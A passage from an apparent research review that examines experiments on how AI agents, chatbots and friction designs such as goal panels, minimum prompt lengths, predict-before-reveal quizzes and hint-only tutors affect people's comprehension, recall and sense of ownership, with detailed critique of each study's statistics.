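The researchers attribute this result to two effects that cancelled out. They estimate that starting from a better game gained agent users about two of the twelve points on the marking scheme, and that weaker comprehension lost them slightly more than two. Part of the gain came from the marking scheme, because a student could not earn points for coloured symbols, for example, if the game had no working turns.

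This account fits the data, but the experiment randomized only whether students used an agent or a chatbot. Students with higher comprehension extended their games more successfully, and they may also have been better programmers in ways that the 12-question background quiz didn't measure. If the account is right, it partly weakens the case for friction, because good code can make up for some missing understanding. Agents have also become much better at writing good code since this experiment, which used the older model GPT-4.1. But when the agent gets something wrong, as it did in the shop example, the developer still needs to understand the discount feature.

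### Friction that amounts to doing the work

The chatbot would not do most of the job, so it was a very strong form of friction rather than a neutral baseline. Seen this way, the experiment is encouraging, because friction raised comprehension from about 67% to 84%. But it did so by removing most of the delegation, and students took longer and produced worse games. A milder measure, such as a question before the agent starts, would have to recover part of those 17 points while the agent still wrote the code. Balepur and colleagues didn't test one, so their result gives a rough idea of how much comprehension could be recovered, but no evidence that a milder measure would do it.

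Agent users recognised that they understood their code less well, and across both groups, students' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their test scores. Students still preferred the agent to the chatbot. Asked how they would like to work on new tasks, even the chatbot users rated an agent 3.9 out of 5, the chatbot 2.7, working without AI 1.9, and being able to switch between agent and chatbot 4.1. One agent user reported, "I didn't have to think at all." A chatbot user felt that the restrictions had helped them remember how to use the code later, while another student asked "What's the point of learning all this" if the AI could build it.

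Unlike the physics students at Harvard, these students mostly knew how much they had learned, but the agent was a quicker way to finish their game and get extra credit. Telling people what they lose is therefore unlikely to make them accept friction unless they expect to need the knowledge.

### What people typed and how they reviewed

Balepur and colleagues compared students within the agent group who used the agent in different ways. These comparisons come closest to testing whether a better request preserves understanding, and look promising at first.

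| What agent users did | Comprehension | Background quiz | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In their prompts* | | | |
| Turned the requirements into code terms | 0.743 | 0.684 | 9 |
| Reported problems for the agent to fix | 0.692 | 0.662 | 5 |
| Copied the requirements | 0.654 | 0.668 | 25 |
| Asked for an explanation of the code | 0.635 | 0.692 | 6 |
| *When reviewing changes* | | | |
| Accepted them file by file | 0.777 | 0.714 | 7 |
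| Accepted them all with one click | 0.664 | 0.669 | 20 |
| Edited or rejected them | 0.661 | 0.682 | 15 |
| Auto-accepted them by sending the next prompt | 0.615 | 0.603 | 6 |

*Scores run from 0 to 1. Students count in every row that applies to them.*

Students who turned requirements into code terms answered about one more question in twelve correctly than students who copied them. But the two groups overlap. Of the 27 agent users, 25 copied requirements at least once, so at least seven of the nine who used code terms also copied. Students could also easily have used code terms because they already understood the code better. One student told the agent which variable to display and which HTML tag to put it in, which requires already knowing something about the code.

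The paper states that students who copied had the lowest comprehension, but its table shows a lower score, 0.635, for those who asked the agent to explain the code. In a regression that adjusts for background, asking for explanations was also associated with lower comprehension than copying. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked for explanations were among the highest scorers. With six students in one study and a handful in the other, neither result is much evidence about the effect of asking for explanations. Perhaps some people ask because they are curious and others because they are lost.

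The difference by reviewing method is larger, with students who accepted changes file by file scoring 0.777 and those who auto-accepted scoring 0.615. But the difference in prior ability is also larger. The file-by-file group had scored 0.11 higher on the background quiz, which alone would account for about a third of the gap, based on the paper's regression. Careful students may also be more likely to review file by file, and there is no evidence here that making careless students accept each file separately would get them to read the changes. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the average chatbot user.

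Oertel and colleagues similarly found that chat assistant users whose prompts contained more words from the task description later took longer to find faults. This makes the association with copying more credible, but the analysis was again unplanned and relied on how people chose to write their prompts.

Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment illustrates how misleading it can be to compare people who chose for themselves how to use AI. People who mainly took answers from the assistant solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked it for hints solved 76%, about as many as the control group (77%). The hints may not explain this difference, because people in the AI group who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%, even though the control group had also worked without AI help. These non-users probably differed from the others in ability or motivation, although the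 short test beforehand had found no significant difference between the groups.

Shen and Tamkin, Balepur and colleagues, and Oertel and colleagues all gave participants written requirements, so nobody had to work out what the program was for or what would count as success. A student who rephrased a requirement in terms of code was thinking about the solution. The shop's developer has no written requirements to copy. To find out whether writing them would give the developer a better understanding of the goal, or of the code, researchers would have to assign people at random to write the fuller request.

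## Experiments that make people write fuller requests

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which participants had to spell out a goal and a plan before an AI system started writing. The scaffolds were two panels of fields, called "metacognitive" because they concern how people plan and monitor their own thinking. Although the participants produced written briefs rather than code, this is the most direct evidence on fuller requests because the researchers also checked what people remembered three days later.

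### The goal panel and the task panel

The 297 participants were American adults recruited online. Each wrote two briefs with the help of a chat assistant, one as a policy analyst advising a city on a four-day week for its employees and the other as a consultant advising a client on launching hybrid work. The order of the briefs varied, and participants earned £20 for each brief that ranked in the top five.

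For the first brief, 153 people had the panels. The other 144 had the same chat window and editable document without them. With the panels, the work went as follows:

1. The participant typed a request, as in any chat.
2. A goal panel appeared before any draft. Its fields covered the message, the intended reader, the effect on that reader, the main objective and the depth of the brief.
3. A task panel followed, which the AI built from the request and the goal. It offered ways to analyse the problem, a structure for the brief and a field for critical considerations.
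4. The participant accepted these options, edited them or asked for different ones in plain language.
5. The AI wrote a draft based on the result, and the participant revised it.

Everyone wrote the second brief without panels. Three days later, the researchers invited people to name the topic of each brief in a survey.

| Outcome | First brief: panels vs no panels | Second brief, without panels: earlier panel users vs others |
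|---|---|---|
| Quality advantage of the panel group | 0.29 standard deviations | 0.21 standard deviations |
| Average time | 27.84 vs 16.35 minutes | 10.78 vs 10.62 minutes |
| Mental load (1–10) | 4.71 vs 3.96 | 4.08 vs 3.93 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1–5) | 4.40 vs 4.77 | not asked |
| Feeling of control (1–5) | 3.78 vs 4.09 | not asked |
| Prompt score (0–39) | not scored | 14.43 vs 11.07 |
| Named the topic three days later | 64.6% vs 45.6% | 54.4% vs 38.0% |

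### Better briefs, at a price

The researchers removed the briefs' formatting, and an AI judge then scored them on seven criteria. The average brief written with panels scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the average brief written without them, which put it above about 61% of that group. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs and gave the panel group a larger advantage, over 0.4 points on a four-point scale in both tasks, compared with less than 0.1 from the judge. The raters saw the original formatting, and the panel group's briefs had more headings, so layout may have swayed them. But the largest difference in their scores, more than a point, was in feasibility, which is hard to explain by headings alone.

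The panels could have improved the first brief just by giving the AI more information, without teaching participants anything. But any advantage on the second brief had to come from something participants had learned, possibly how to write prompts. An AI model rated everyone's prompts for the second brief on 13 features, such as whether they named a reader or divided the work into steps. Earlier panel users scored 14.43 out of 39, compared with 11.07 for the other participants.

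This gap partly reflects copying. Anyone who pasted in the assignment's wording scored zero, as 37% of earlier panel users and 44% of the others did. Without these people, the averages are about 22.8 and 19.7. So a little under half of the original gap comes from a difference in copying rates that could easily be due to chance. The rest suggests that some people carried the panels' questions over to the next task, which is a useful skill in delegating but different from understanding either brief.

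Panel users spent about eleven and a half minutes longer on the first brief. They reported more frustration and more trouble keeping track of their ideas, and they rated the AI as less helpful. Kewenig and colleagues conclude that ease of use can understate the value of support, and they compare this with the Harvard physics students who learned more while feeling they learned less. But the participants may have judged correctly, because they had spent 70% more time on a brief that the AI judge scored only slightly higher, and they couldn't know the next one would also improve. Some complained about having to specify everything up front, and one wanted "options to refine what I had done first time".

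### What people remembered three days later

Among survey respondents, 64.6% of the panel group named the topic of their first brief, compared with 45.6% of the control group. With about 80 people in each group, the difference is roughly 15 people.

The paper also gives an odds ratio of 5.07 for the first brief, which sounds like a much larger effect. The odds of remembering are the share of people who remember divided by the share who don't. They were 64.6/35.4, or 1.82, in the panel group and 45.6/54.4, or 0.84, in the control group, so the raw odds ratio is about 2.2.

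Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The raw figure compares the two groups as wholes. The 5.07 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences in people's underlying tendency to remember, and it estimates how much the panels help people with the same tendency. The model also adjusts for things like how often people use AI.

An invented example shows why the second figure can be so much larger. Suppose a third of people have a 5% chance of remembering, a third have a 50% chance and a third have a 95% chance. If the panels multiply everyone's odds by five, those chances rise to 21%, 83% and 99%. The average chance rises from 50% to 68%, which means the group's odds have only about doubled. The people who started at 95% had little room to improve, and most of those who started at 5% still forget.

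The odds ratio of 5.07 has a 95% interval of 1.21 to 21.25. If someone had an even chance of remembering without the panels, their chance with them would be between 55% and 96%, with a best estimate of 84%. The panels might therefore make little difference, or they might make remembering nearly certain. The plain percentages are more useful to an employer who wants to know how many more staff would remember, but they are also imprecise. The gap between them is 19 points, with a rough 95% interval of 4 to 34 points.

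Only 159 people returned for the survey, about half of those who could have, and return rates were almost identical in the two groups. Dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the groups would have tied overall only if the people who stayed away had a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction. When the researchers estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each person, the odds ratio was 3.24, with an interval from 1.11 to 9.49. This estimate assumes that people who stayed away remembered about as much as similar people who came back, which nobody can check.

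The scoring is a bigger problem. To allow for people who mixed up the order of the tasks, the researchers accepted either topic as a correct answer for either brief. A person who remembered only the four-day week and wrote it in both boxes would therefore get credit twice, so the second brief's result doesn't independently confirm the first's. The rule may also have inflated the odds ratio of 5.07. It makes people look more consistent than they were, and the more consistently people differ from one another, the further the model's odds ratio moves from the raw one.

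Extra time could also explain the better recall, since panel users spent much longer with their first topic and the recall model doesn't adjust for this. Both groups spent the same time on the second brief, so better recall of that topic would normally count against this explanation. But the scoring was so lenient that some of the credit for the second brief may reflect memory of the first.

How hard people tried in the survey may also have affected the results. More than half of the control group failed to name a topic they had written about for a quarter of an hour. Participants were told they could write "Don't remember", and the £30 rewards went to randomly chosen returning participants, so people earned nothing extra for careful answers. If the panels made the work feel more important, panel users may have tried harder to answer.

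Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. This matters most for results near the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-values for recall were 0.026 and 0.046. They also asked people to write down everything they remembered about each proposal and to tick the benefits they had discussed. Those answers would have been much better evidence of understanding, but the paper gives results only for naming the topic.

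The developer of the online shop could name the topic three days later by remembering that they had asked for discount codes, without remembering any rule about refunds or how the code applies it. The experiment thus offers some evidence that writing a fuller request helps people remember its topic, but that is the smallest part of understanding the goal, and the experiment did not measure understanding of the result.

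### Choosing a goal and writing one

The panels also required less articulation than the proposal would. The AI generated the options, and participants could complete the form mostly by accepting them. Kewenig and colleagues compared the full panels with no panels, so they can't tell whether people benefited from writing, choosing, reading the AI's suggestions or spending more time. A blank form with the same questions would have helped separate these explanations.

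Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, made a cleaner comparison, though with personal goals. In a preregistered experiment, 470 American adults first wrote at least 100 words about their past year. A randomly chosen half then wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other half had to retype, word for word, three goals that an AI model had written based on their reflections. Both groups therefore reflected and typed, but only the first had to formulate the goals.

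Two weeks later, 332 people came back and wrote down what they remembered. Those who had formulated their own goals recalled both the general aim and details such as amounts and deadlines more accurately, as the generation effect would predict. Two weeks is a long delay for research on that effect.

However, the two groups remembered different goals. People who write their own goals may pick something they have wanted for years, which they would remember anyway. Slamecka and Graf designed their word experiments to rule out this kind of advantage. People who had written their own goals also acted on more of them during the two weeks, which would have refreshed their memory. Even so, the result suggests that a developer who approves a goal drafted by the agent, or even types it out, will remember it less well than one who writes their own.

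The AI's goals were better by the usual standards. They were more specific and easier to measure, and scored 4.69 out of 5 against 3.70. A form that lets the AI fill in the goal may therefore improve the request but leave people remembering it less well. Chi and colleagues recommend that people write the first draft and the AI suggest revisions, but they did not test this.

### Copying as a way round articulation

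In the second task of the experiment with briefs, 119 of the 297 participants (40%) pasted in text from the assignment. The researchers counted anyone who reproduced at least 13 consecutive words of the 26-word task reminder, or half of the longer scenario, in any prompt. Some of these people may also have added good instructions of their own. Working through two panels about goals and plans just beforehand didn't clearly make people less likely to copy.

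Copying is often sensible, because the assignment already contains the requirements and a capable AI can work from them directly. Most of the coding students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment also copied their assignments. Who wrote the words may not affect the quality of the output, but the person who pastes them has not had to decide what they want or put it into their own words. At work, the shop's developer could paste in the owner's email asking for discount codes and send a long, detailed request without having read past the first line.

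A tool that requires longer prompts can't easily make people put more thought into them. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested a chatbot that refused prompts under 20 words. One participant padded ordinary requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier answers into new prompts. The software already checked for repeated sentences. A stricter filter could catch these tricks and reject text that matches the assignment, but it would probably miss a paraphrase written by another AI.

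### Making prompts longer

Research on longer prompts mostly measures psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" regardless of who legally owns it. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024), 31 people each produced four short stories of 150 to 200 words. They wrote one themselves and prompted an AI model for the other three, with a different minimum prompt length each time.

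| What people had to write | Ownership (1–7) | Time in minutes | Mental demand (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| A prompt of at least 50 words | 3.90 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| A prompt of at least 150 words | 4.57 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 9.5 | 4.1 |

The 50-word minimum recovered almost half of the ownership that people lost when they typed only three words. The 150-word minimum recovered about 60%, but it saved people only about a minute compared with writing the story themselves, and they found the work almost as demanding. A second experiment with 34 people raised the minimum to 175 and then 200 words. Ownership stayed at about 4.6, well below the 6.19 for unaided writing.

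Most people used the extra words to describe the plot. But a prompt can only describe most of a story if it is nearly as long as the story. When an agent changes nine files after a one-line request, a request nearly as long as the changes would run to many pages. Fifty words about a discount feature would cover a much smaller share of the result than fifty words about a 150-word story.

The two kinds of work also differ in how closely the request resembles the result. Someone who has dictated the plot of a story already knows what happens in it, while a developer who has written a refund rule still hasn't seen the code that applies it. Even if these experiments had tested understanding and found a gain, the gain might not carry over to code.

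Since few people would tolerate a strict minimum length in everyday use, Joshi and Vogel also tried making short prompts slower to send. People had to hold down the submit button, but for less time if their prompt was longer. With a maximum delay of 20 seconds, a 15-word prompt took 18 seconds to send and a 150-word prompt took none. Among 156 people, prompts averaged 35 words without a delay and 77 with the 20-second maximum. Raising the maximum to 60 seconds made no further difference.

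These averages combine different responses to the delay. On their first story, about half of the people with a delay tried to send a prompt and then lengthened it, while 46% did not change the length. Some of that 46% were already writing long prompts, and others just held the button. One person who held it said that doing so took "far less time and effort" than writing.

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) then tested whether such delays raise ownership. It compared a delayed button with a slider that people had to move up and down, up to 225 times for the shortest prompts. The median prompt grew from 15 words with an ordinary button to 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. Ownership rose from about 28 out of 100 to 41 and 48. However, all 29 participants used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase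 may have come from practice or growing interest in the task.

In a follow-up with 30 other people, whenever the writer paused, an AI model suggested questions such as how the relationship between the characters influences the story. With the delay or the slider, the median prompt was now at least 150 words, over 100 words longer than without suggestions. Yet ownership was not reliably higher than in the first group. The samples were small enough to miss a moderate gain, but tripling the prompt length should have had a clear effect if length itself were what mattered. Across both experiments, ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding people found the task than to how much they wrote.

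Joshi and Vogel did not test what participants knew about their stories afterwards. Mental demand suggests that people were thinking, which could help them understand their stories, but people can also find a task demanding without learning from it. One participant said that moving the slider up and down had created "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it".

### Why ownership is not understanding

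According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), people can come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it intimately or investing themselves in it. Only the second involves knowledge of the thing. The shop's developer might spend an hour arguing for discount codes and writing a long request for them, and feel strongly that the feature is theirs, without learning how it handles refunds. A new colleague who reads the feature's refund code line by line may understand it better but feel that the feature belongs to someone else.

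People also mean different things by "ownership". When Chen and Gero asked 24 participants what owning a text meant to them, 17 mentioned how much of the work a human had done. Others mentioned where the ideas came from or who had chosen the wording. One said that a text was theirs if they could answer any question about it. That definition is close to understanding, but a rating scale doesn't show who had it in mind.

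In Chi and colleagues' goal-setting experiment, people felt less ownership of AI-written goals but did not report understanding them less. People who received AI-written goals rated their ownership at 4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for people who wrote their own. The two groups gave almost the same ratings, 6.18 and 6.07, when asked whether they knew what each goal specifically required.

Chen and Gero measured ownership and memory in the same people, which few others have done. Each participant wrote eight short texts: one without AI, one with an ordinary chatbot, and six with chatbots that each added a different kind of friction. About 15 minutes after finishing, they had to reproduce what they had written. All six kinds of friction raised ownership, including one that showed the chatbot's answer only while the user held down four keys in different corners of the keyboard. Five clearly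 improved recall. In the sixth, people had to draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. This raised ownership by about one point out of five, as much as the four-key version did, but its small effect on recall could have been due to chance. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea and then adopted the chatbot's finished prose without reading it closely.

The 20-word minimum was one of the five kinds of friction that improved recall. However, the chatbot also limited its answers to about half the length of the prompt, and one participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Participants needed 50 to 80 words, so they had to write much of the text themselves. People remember what they have written, which may explain the improvement better than the fuller requests do. Participants took 6.6 minutes on average, compared with 3.2 with the ordinary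 chatbot. Every kind of friction took longer on average than writing the text without AI.

Ownership might still help with oversight by making people care what happens to the work. In the goal-setting experiment, 73% of the people who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them after two weeks, compared with 47% of those with AI-written goals. Differences in ownership accounted for about a third of the effect on whether people acted. A developer who feels that the discount feature is theirs may be more inclined to test a refund before a customer asks for one. But Chi and colleagues also mention the IKEA effect, the tendency to value something more because you assembled it yourself, whatever its quality, so the same developer could be slower to believe that the feature is costing the shop money.

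## Experiments that require an attempt, a prediction or an explanation

A developer can write a long request and never look at the code that comes back. If the system asks them to predict, trace or explain that code, they have to think about the solution itself, and laboratory research on prediction and self-explanation suggests that this should help. Researchers have tried this approach with programming, creative work, essays and school mathematics, and most then tested participants without AI. The tests mainly measured skill, because participants were usually there to learn or practise something. Few measured what participants knew about the work they had just finished.

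### Making students work for the code

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) built seven versions of a coding assistant that each made students do something before they could use its code. They compared these with an ordinary assistant that showed the code and an explanation immediately.

Lead-and-Reveal was the most promising version at first. Suppose a student asks for a program that checks whether the brackets in a formula match. The assistant generates the program but hides it, and asks what should happen when the program reaches an opening bracket. The student picks from several answers, and the right one is to put the bracket on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. Once the student has chosen it, the assistant reveals the line of code that does this and explains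 how it fits into the solution. The assistant then asks the next question, and continues until the whole program is visible.

In Trace-and-Predict, the student sees the code immediately and steps through it with a sample input, watching the variables change. At difficult points they can't continue until they predict a variable's next value. They get three tries before the answer appears.

Explain-Before-Usage highlights parts of the finished code and shows the student three to five questions about them. The student answers in their own words, and an AI model scores each answer from 0 to 5 and gives feedback. Of the seven versions, this one is closest to the comprehension gates that some developers recommend to each other. The other four make students put scrambled lines in order, find planted errors, write the code from an outline, or type over the finished code line by line.

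The first experiment involved 82 students from a university course on data structures. The researchers divided them into eight groups of 10 or 11 with similar scores on a short pretest, and each group practised on four tasks with one version of the assistant. After a break, the students wrote two similar programs from scratch without AI.

| Version of the assistant | First experiment: score without AI | First experiment: minutes of practice | Second experiment: score without AI | Second experiment: minutes of practice |
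|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI output | 31.5 | 9.9 | 57.6 | 7.8 |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 58.3 | 15.2 | 55.0 | 14.3 |
| Trace-and-Predict | 54.1 | not reported | 64.3 | 20.9 |
| Scrambled lines | 54.1 | 17.6 | not included | not included |

*Scores are averages out of 100. The two experiments used different tests and revised versions of the assistant.*

### What groups of ten can tell

In the first experiment, the Lead-and-Reveal group scored almost 27 points higher than the group with plain AI output (p = .058). Seven independent comparisons at the usual threshold of .05 carry about a 30% chance of at least one false positive, so Kazemitabaar and colleagues divided the threshold by seven, to .007. None of their techniques came close to meeting it.

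That doesn't mean the techniques failed. Students' scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 28 points in the plain group and 40 in the Lead-and-Reveal group. With so few students, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 58 points, so the questions might have slightly lowered the average score or nearly tripled it. Adjusting for the seven comparisons widens the interval to about −18 to 72 points.

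The best of seven results is also likely to look better than it is. With ten students in a group and scores this scattered, a group's average can easily be 12 points off. If all seven techniques were equally good, the highest-scoring group would still be expected to score about 16 points above the overall average. The researchers estimated they would have needed 153 students for a good chance of detecting differences as large as those they saw.

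Students with Lead-and-Reveal also spent about 50% longer practicing than those with plain output, so, as with the goal and task panels, some of the benefit may have come from the extra time on the material. However, students with plain output ran the finished code 3.9 times on average, a useful step that those who had traced it mostly skipped (0.6 times). Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that the tracers ran it less because they had already seen it run. But a developer who has just answered a quiz about a new feature might also feel that they have already checked it, and not try out a refund.

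Some of the students' complaints would apply to delegated work too. One student who had to explain the code said the questions didn't help them understand "the code as a whole, just little bits of it". With Lead-and-Reveal, students who had a different solution in mind had to abandon it, and one felt they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing". There are several reasonable places to store a discount, so a tool that accepts only the agent's choice would mark other good designs as wrong. The developer might then learn to guess what agents usually do instead of thinking about the shop.

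### The second experiment

Kazemitabaar and colleagues then revised the two techniques they considered best and tested them on 42 other students. In Lead-and-Reveal, students now had to describe the next step in their own words instead of choosing from given answers, which made it a much better test of articulation. An AI model gave them hints if something was missing. In Trace-and-Predict, students now answered questions about whole blocks of code and also had to give explanations. Each student used both techniques and the plain assistant, on different topics and in varying order, and later filled in missing lines in six programs without AI.

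In the second experiment, the advantage of Lead-and-Reveal disappeared. Students scored 55.0 on the topics they had practised with it, compared with 57.6 for plain output and 64.3 for Trace-and-Predict, and chance could explain all of these differences. A rough 95% interval for the difference between Lead-and-Reveal and plain output runs from −20 to 15 points. This interval is probably too wide, because it treats each student's two scores as unrelated. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a 27-point gain, at least for the revised technique and the new test.

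There are several possible reasons. Filling in a few lines is easier than writing a program from scratch, so the test may have detected less of what students had missed. Plain output had also improved, because students could now hover over any line to read an explanation. Every student used all three versions in one session, so answering questions about one program may have made them read the next more carefully. The first experiment's result may also have been due to chance.

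Lead-and-Reveal took 1.8 times as long as plain output, and Trace-and-Predict took 2.7 times as long. Students also rated Trace-and-Predict as the most demanding, although they got more of its questions right (76%, compared with 58% for Lead-and-Reveal). Some found its questions too simple or repetitive, so the extra effort may have come from tedium rather than difficult thinking.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that Lead-and-Reveal helped students judge their own ability. After each topic, students rated how confident they were that they could write, change or extend similar code without AI. Their confidence correlated with their later scores at 0.26 for Lead-and-Reveal, 0.16 for plain output and 0.15 for Trace-and-Predict. Only the Lead-and-Reveal correlation was statistically significant (p = .017).

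This is weaker evidence than it sounds. All three correlations are low, and chance could easily produce the difference between 0.26 and 0.16 in a study of this size. The p-value is also consistent with a calculation that counted each of the 42 students' two test scores as a separate data point, for 84 in total, but two scores from the same student aren't independent. With one data point per student, a correlation of 0.26 would have a p-value of about .10. So the experiment gives little reason to think that a developer who has answered the agent's questions will be better at judging when to ask a colleague for help.

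### Trying first and using AI afterwards

A system can have people produce their own solution before they see the AI's, instead of quizzing them on the AI's solution. *Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026) tested this with 196 university students, who had to improve a product creatively. One group worked alone, and another used ChatGPT however they liked. A third group first came up with their own ideas, then worked with ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Afterwards, everyone had to invent a new product without AI.

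On the first task, students who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative solutions, and those who had to think before using it did no better than those who worked without it. On the second task, students who had thought first were more creative than both other groups, and the free users did about as well as those who had never had ChatGPT. A manager who judged the two ways of using ChatGPT by the first task alone would have chosen free use, which taught students less.

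Thinking first can't be the whole explanation, because the students who worked alone also came up with their own ideas. Unlike the guided students, they couldn't then improve those ideas with ChatGPT. Most students who used ChatGPT freely just told it to produce the solution. The guided students' sequence resembles the one in research on guessing, where a first attempt helps if people then get the right answer. But the guided students had also received a procedure for creative work, and they may simply have followed it again on the second task. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that followed the same procedure without ChatGPT.

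In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who thought of their own ideas before using AI ended up with ideas less similar to the AI's than people who used it from the start. They also wrote more ideas, 5.6 on average compared with 3.9, though that difference could be due to chance. Similarity matters for error detection as well as for creativity, because someone who took their idea from the AI has no independent idea to check it against.

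### When starting alone hurts

Thinking first takes time, which people who delegate work are often trying to save. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied both when people could use AI and how much time they had. Their 393 American participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused if all lawsuits were dropped. They had to write an essay defending their decision, working from seven documents that included a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a trade union's resolution and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

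People could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of their time, the last third, all of it or none of it. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot study without a time limit had taken about 20 minutes. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, people summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory.

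| When AI was available | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 10 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

When people had only ten minutes to write an essay, those who had to start alone and got AI at the end scored lowest, about half as much as those who started with AI. They had little more than three minutes left when the chatbot became available, and 38% said they couldn't use it effectively. In that time, they added fewer than one argument each on average. People who never had AI scored between the other groups, but their differences from each of those groups could be due to chance.

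With thirty minutes, people who started without AI tended to write better essays than those who started with it. None of the differences between individual groups was statistically reliable, so these results don't establish that starting with AI made the essays worse. The evidence is much stronger that extra time helped some groups more than others. It added 3.9 points for people who got AI at the end and 3.0 for people who never had it, but only 1.2 for those who had it throughout and 0.7 for those who had it at the start.

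The group with early access had 20 minutes alone with the documents after losing the chatbot, as long as the group with late access had before getting it. People who started alone found many more arguments of their own when they had more time, while people who started with AI found hardly any more. Those with constant access saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in the chatbot's answers but put only 4.4 in their essays, including any they had thought of themselves. They seem to have stopped looking once they had a plausible set of arguments.

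The recall test comes closer to measuring whether people understand the result than most tests in this field, because it covers the material behind a particular decision. With thirty minutes, people without AI remembered about one more of the seven documents than people with constant access. People with late access scored in between, not reliably different from either group. With ten minutes, all groups remembered about two documents. But when people judged whether eight factual statements were right, the timing of AI access made no clear difference, so those who relied on AI had still retained some of the material. The researchers ran both tests immediately after the essay, not days later.

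Late access had one clear advantage over no access, which was that it led to less one-sided essays. People who got AI at the end wrote 3.4 more arguments on one side than on the other, compared with 4.4 for people who worked alone for thirty minutes. Eight people had written only arguments against the offer, then added about two in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot could fill this gap because they had already thought the problem through. However, the groups rated their own critical thinking almost equally, so participants would probably not have noticed which arrangement worked better for them.

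Sketching a design before looking at the agent's version may well be worthwhile if the shop's developer has an afternoon for the discount feature. But if the checkout is broken and customers are waiting, requiring a sketch first could leave the developer with an unfinished sketch and no time to read the agent's fix.

### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of AI help in secondary-school mathematics, with nearly a thousand students. One group practised with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, another with a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, and a third without AI. All three groups later took a test without AI.

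According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test (for example, about 50 points instead of 60). *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the underlying paper, attributes the drop to students using the AI as a "crutch" during practice. Students with a tutor version of ChatGPT solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but their test scores were no better.

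The guardrails therefore removed most of the harm that ordinary ChatGPT did, but students who more than doubled their practice results with them showed no improvement later. Getting a hint at every difficult step may have given them little practice in finding those steps themselves. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. A company that tested its developers' understanding while they had the agent's help could overestimate it in the same way.

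### Learning more with less effort

The mathematics experiment supports the common view that AI harms learning by sparing people effort, but Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that AI can spare people effort and still help them learn to write. In one of their experiments, 2,238 adults recruited online rewrote a bad cover letter and then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "Less is more". For practice, some rewrote another letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, others rewrote it alone, and the rest did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI.

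People who had practised with AI made about a quarter as many keystrokes as those who had practised alone, finished slightly sooner and reported less effort. Yet the letters they wrote afterwards were 0.38 standard deviations better, which put the average AI user above about 65% of those who had practised alone. The advantage was just as large a day later. By then, people who had practised alone were no better than people who hadn't practised at all. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

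A further experiment with 2,003 people tested whether using the tool mattered. One group only saw a letter that the AI had rewritten and couldn't edit anything. They spent over two minutes less than people who practised with the tool but improved just as much, and both groups did better than people who had practised alone. In another experiment, the AI tool led to scores 0.20 standard deviations higher than personal feedback from professional editors did.

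Some of this advantage may come from the scoring, because an AI model judged the letters by the same five principles that the tool applied, which favours people who have just seen what the tool produces. Human raters, who chose which of two applicants to interview, found smaller differences. They preferred letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone, and they saw no difference between the AI tool and the professional editors. But they also preferred letters by people who had only seen an example to those by people who had practised alone, so the benefit wasn't only a result of using an AI judge.

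The letters and the mathematics problems differ in how much of the work the finished product shows. Someone who compares a rambling letter with a short one can see almost everything the writer did. The answer to an equation doesn't show the method, so Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming. Their participants had also just had a lesson, so they knew what to look for in the example. A developer who looks at nine changed files sees the final code, but not the designs the agent rejected or the refund code it left alone.

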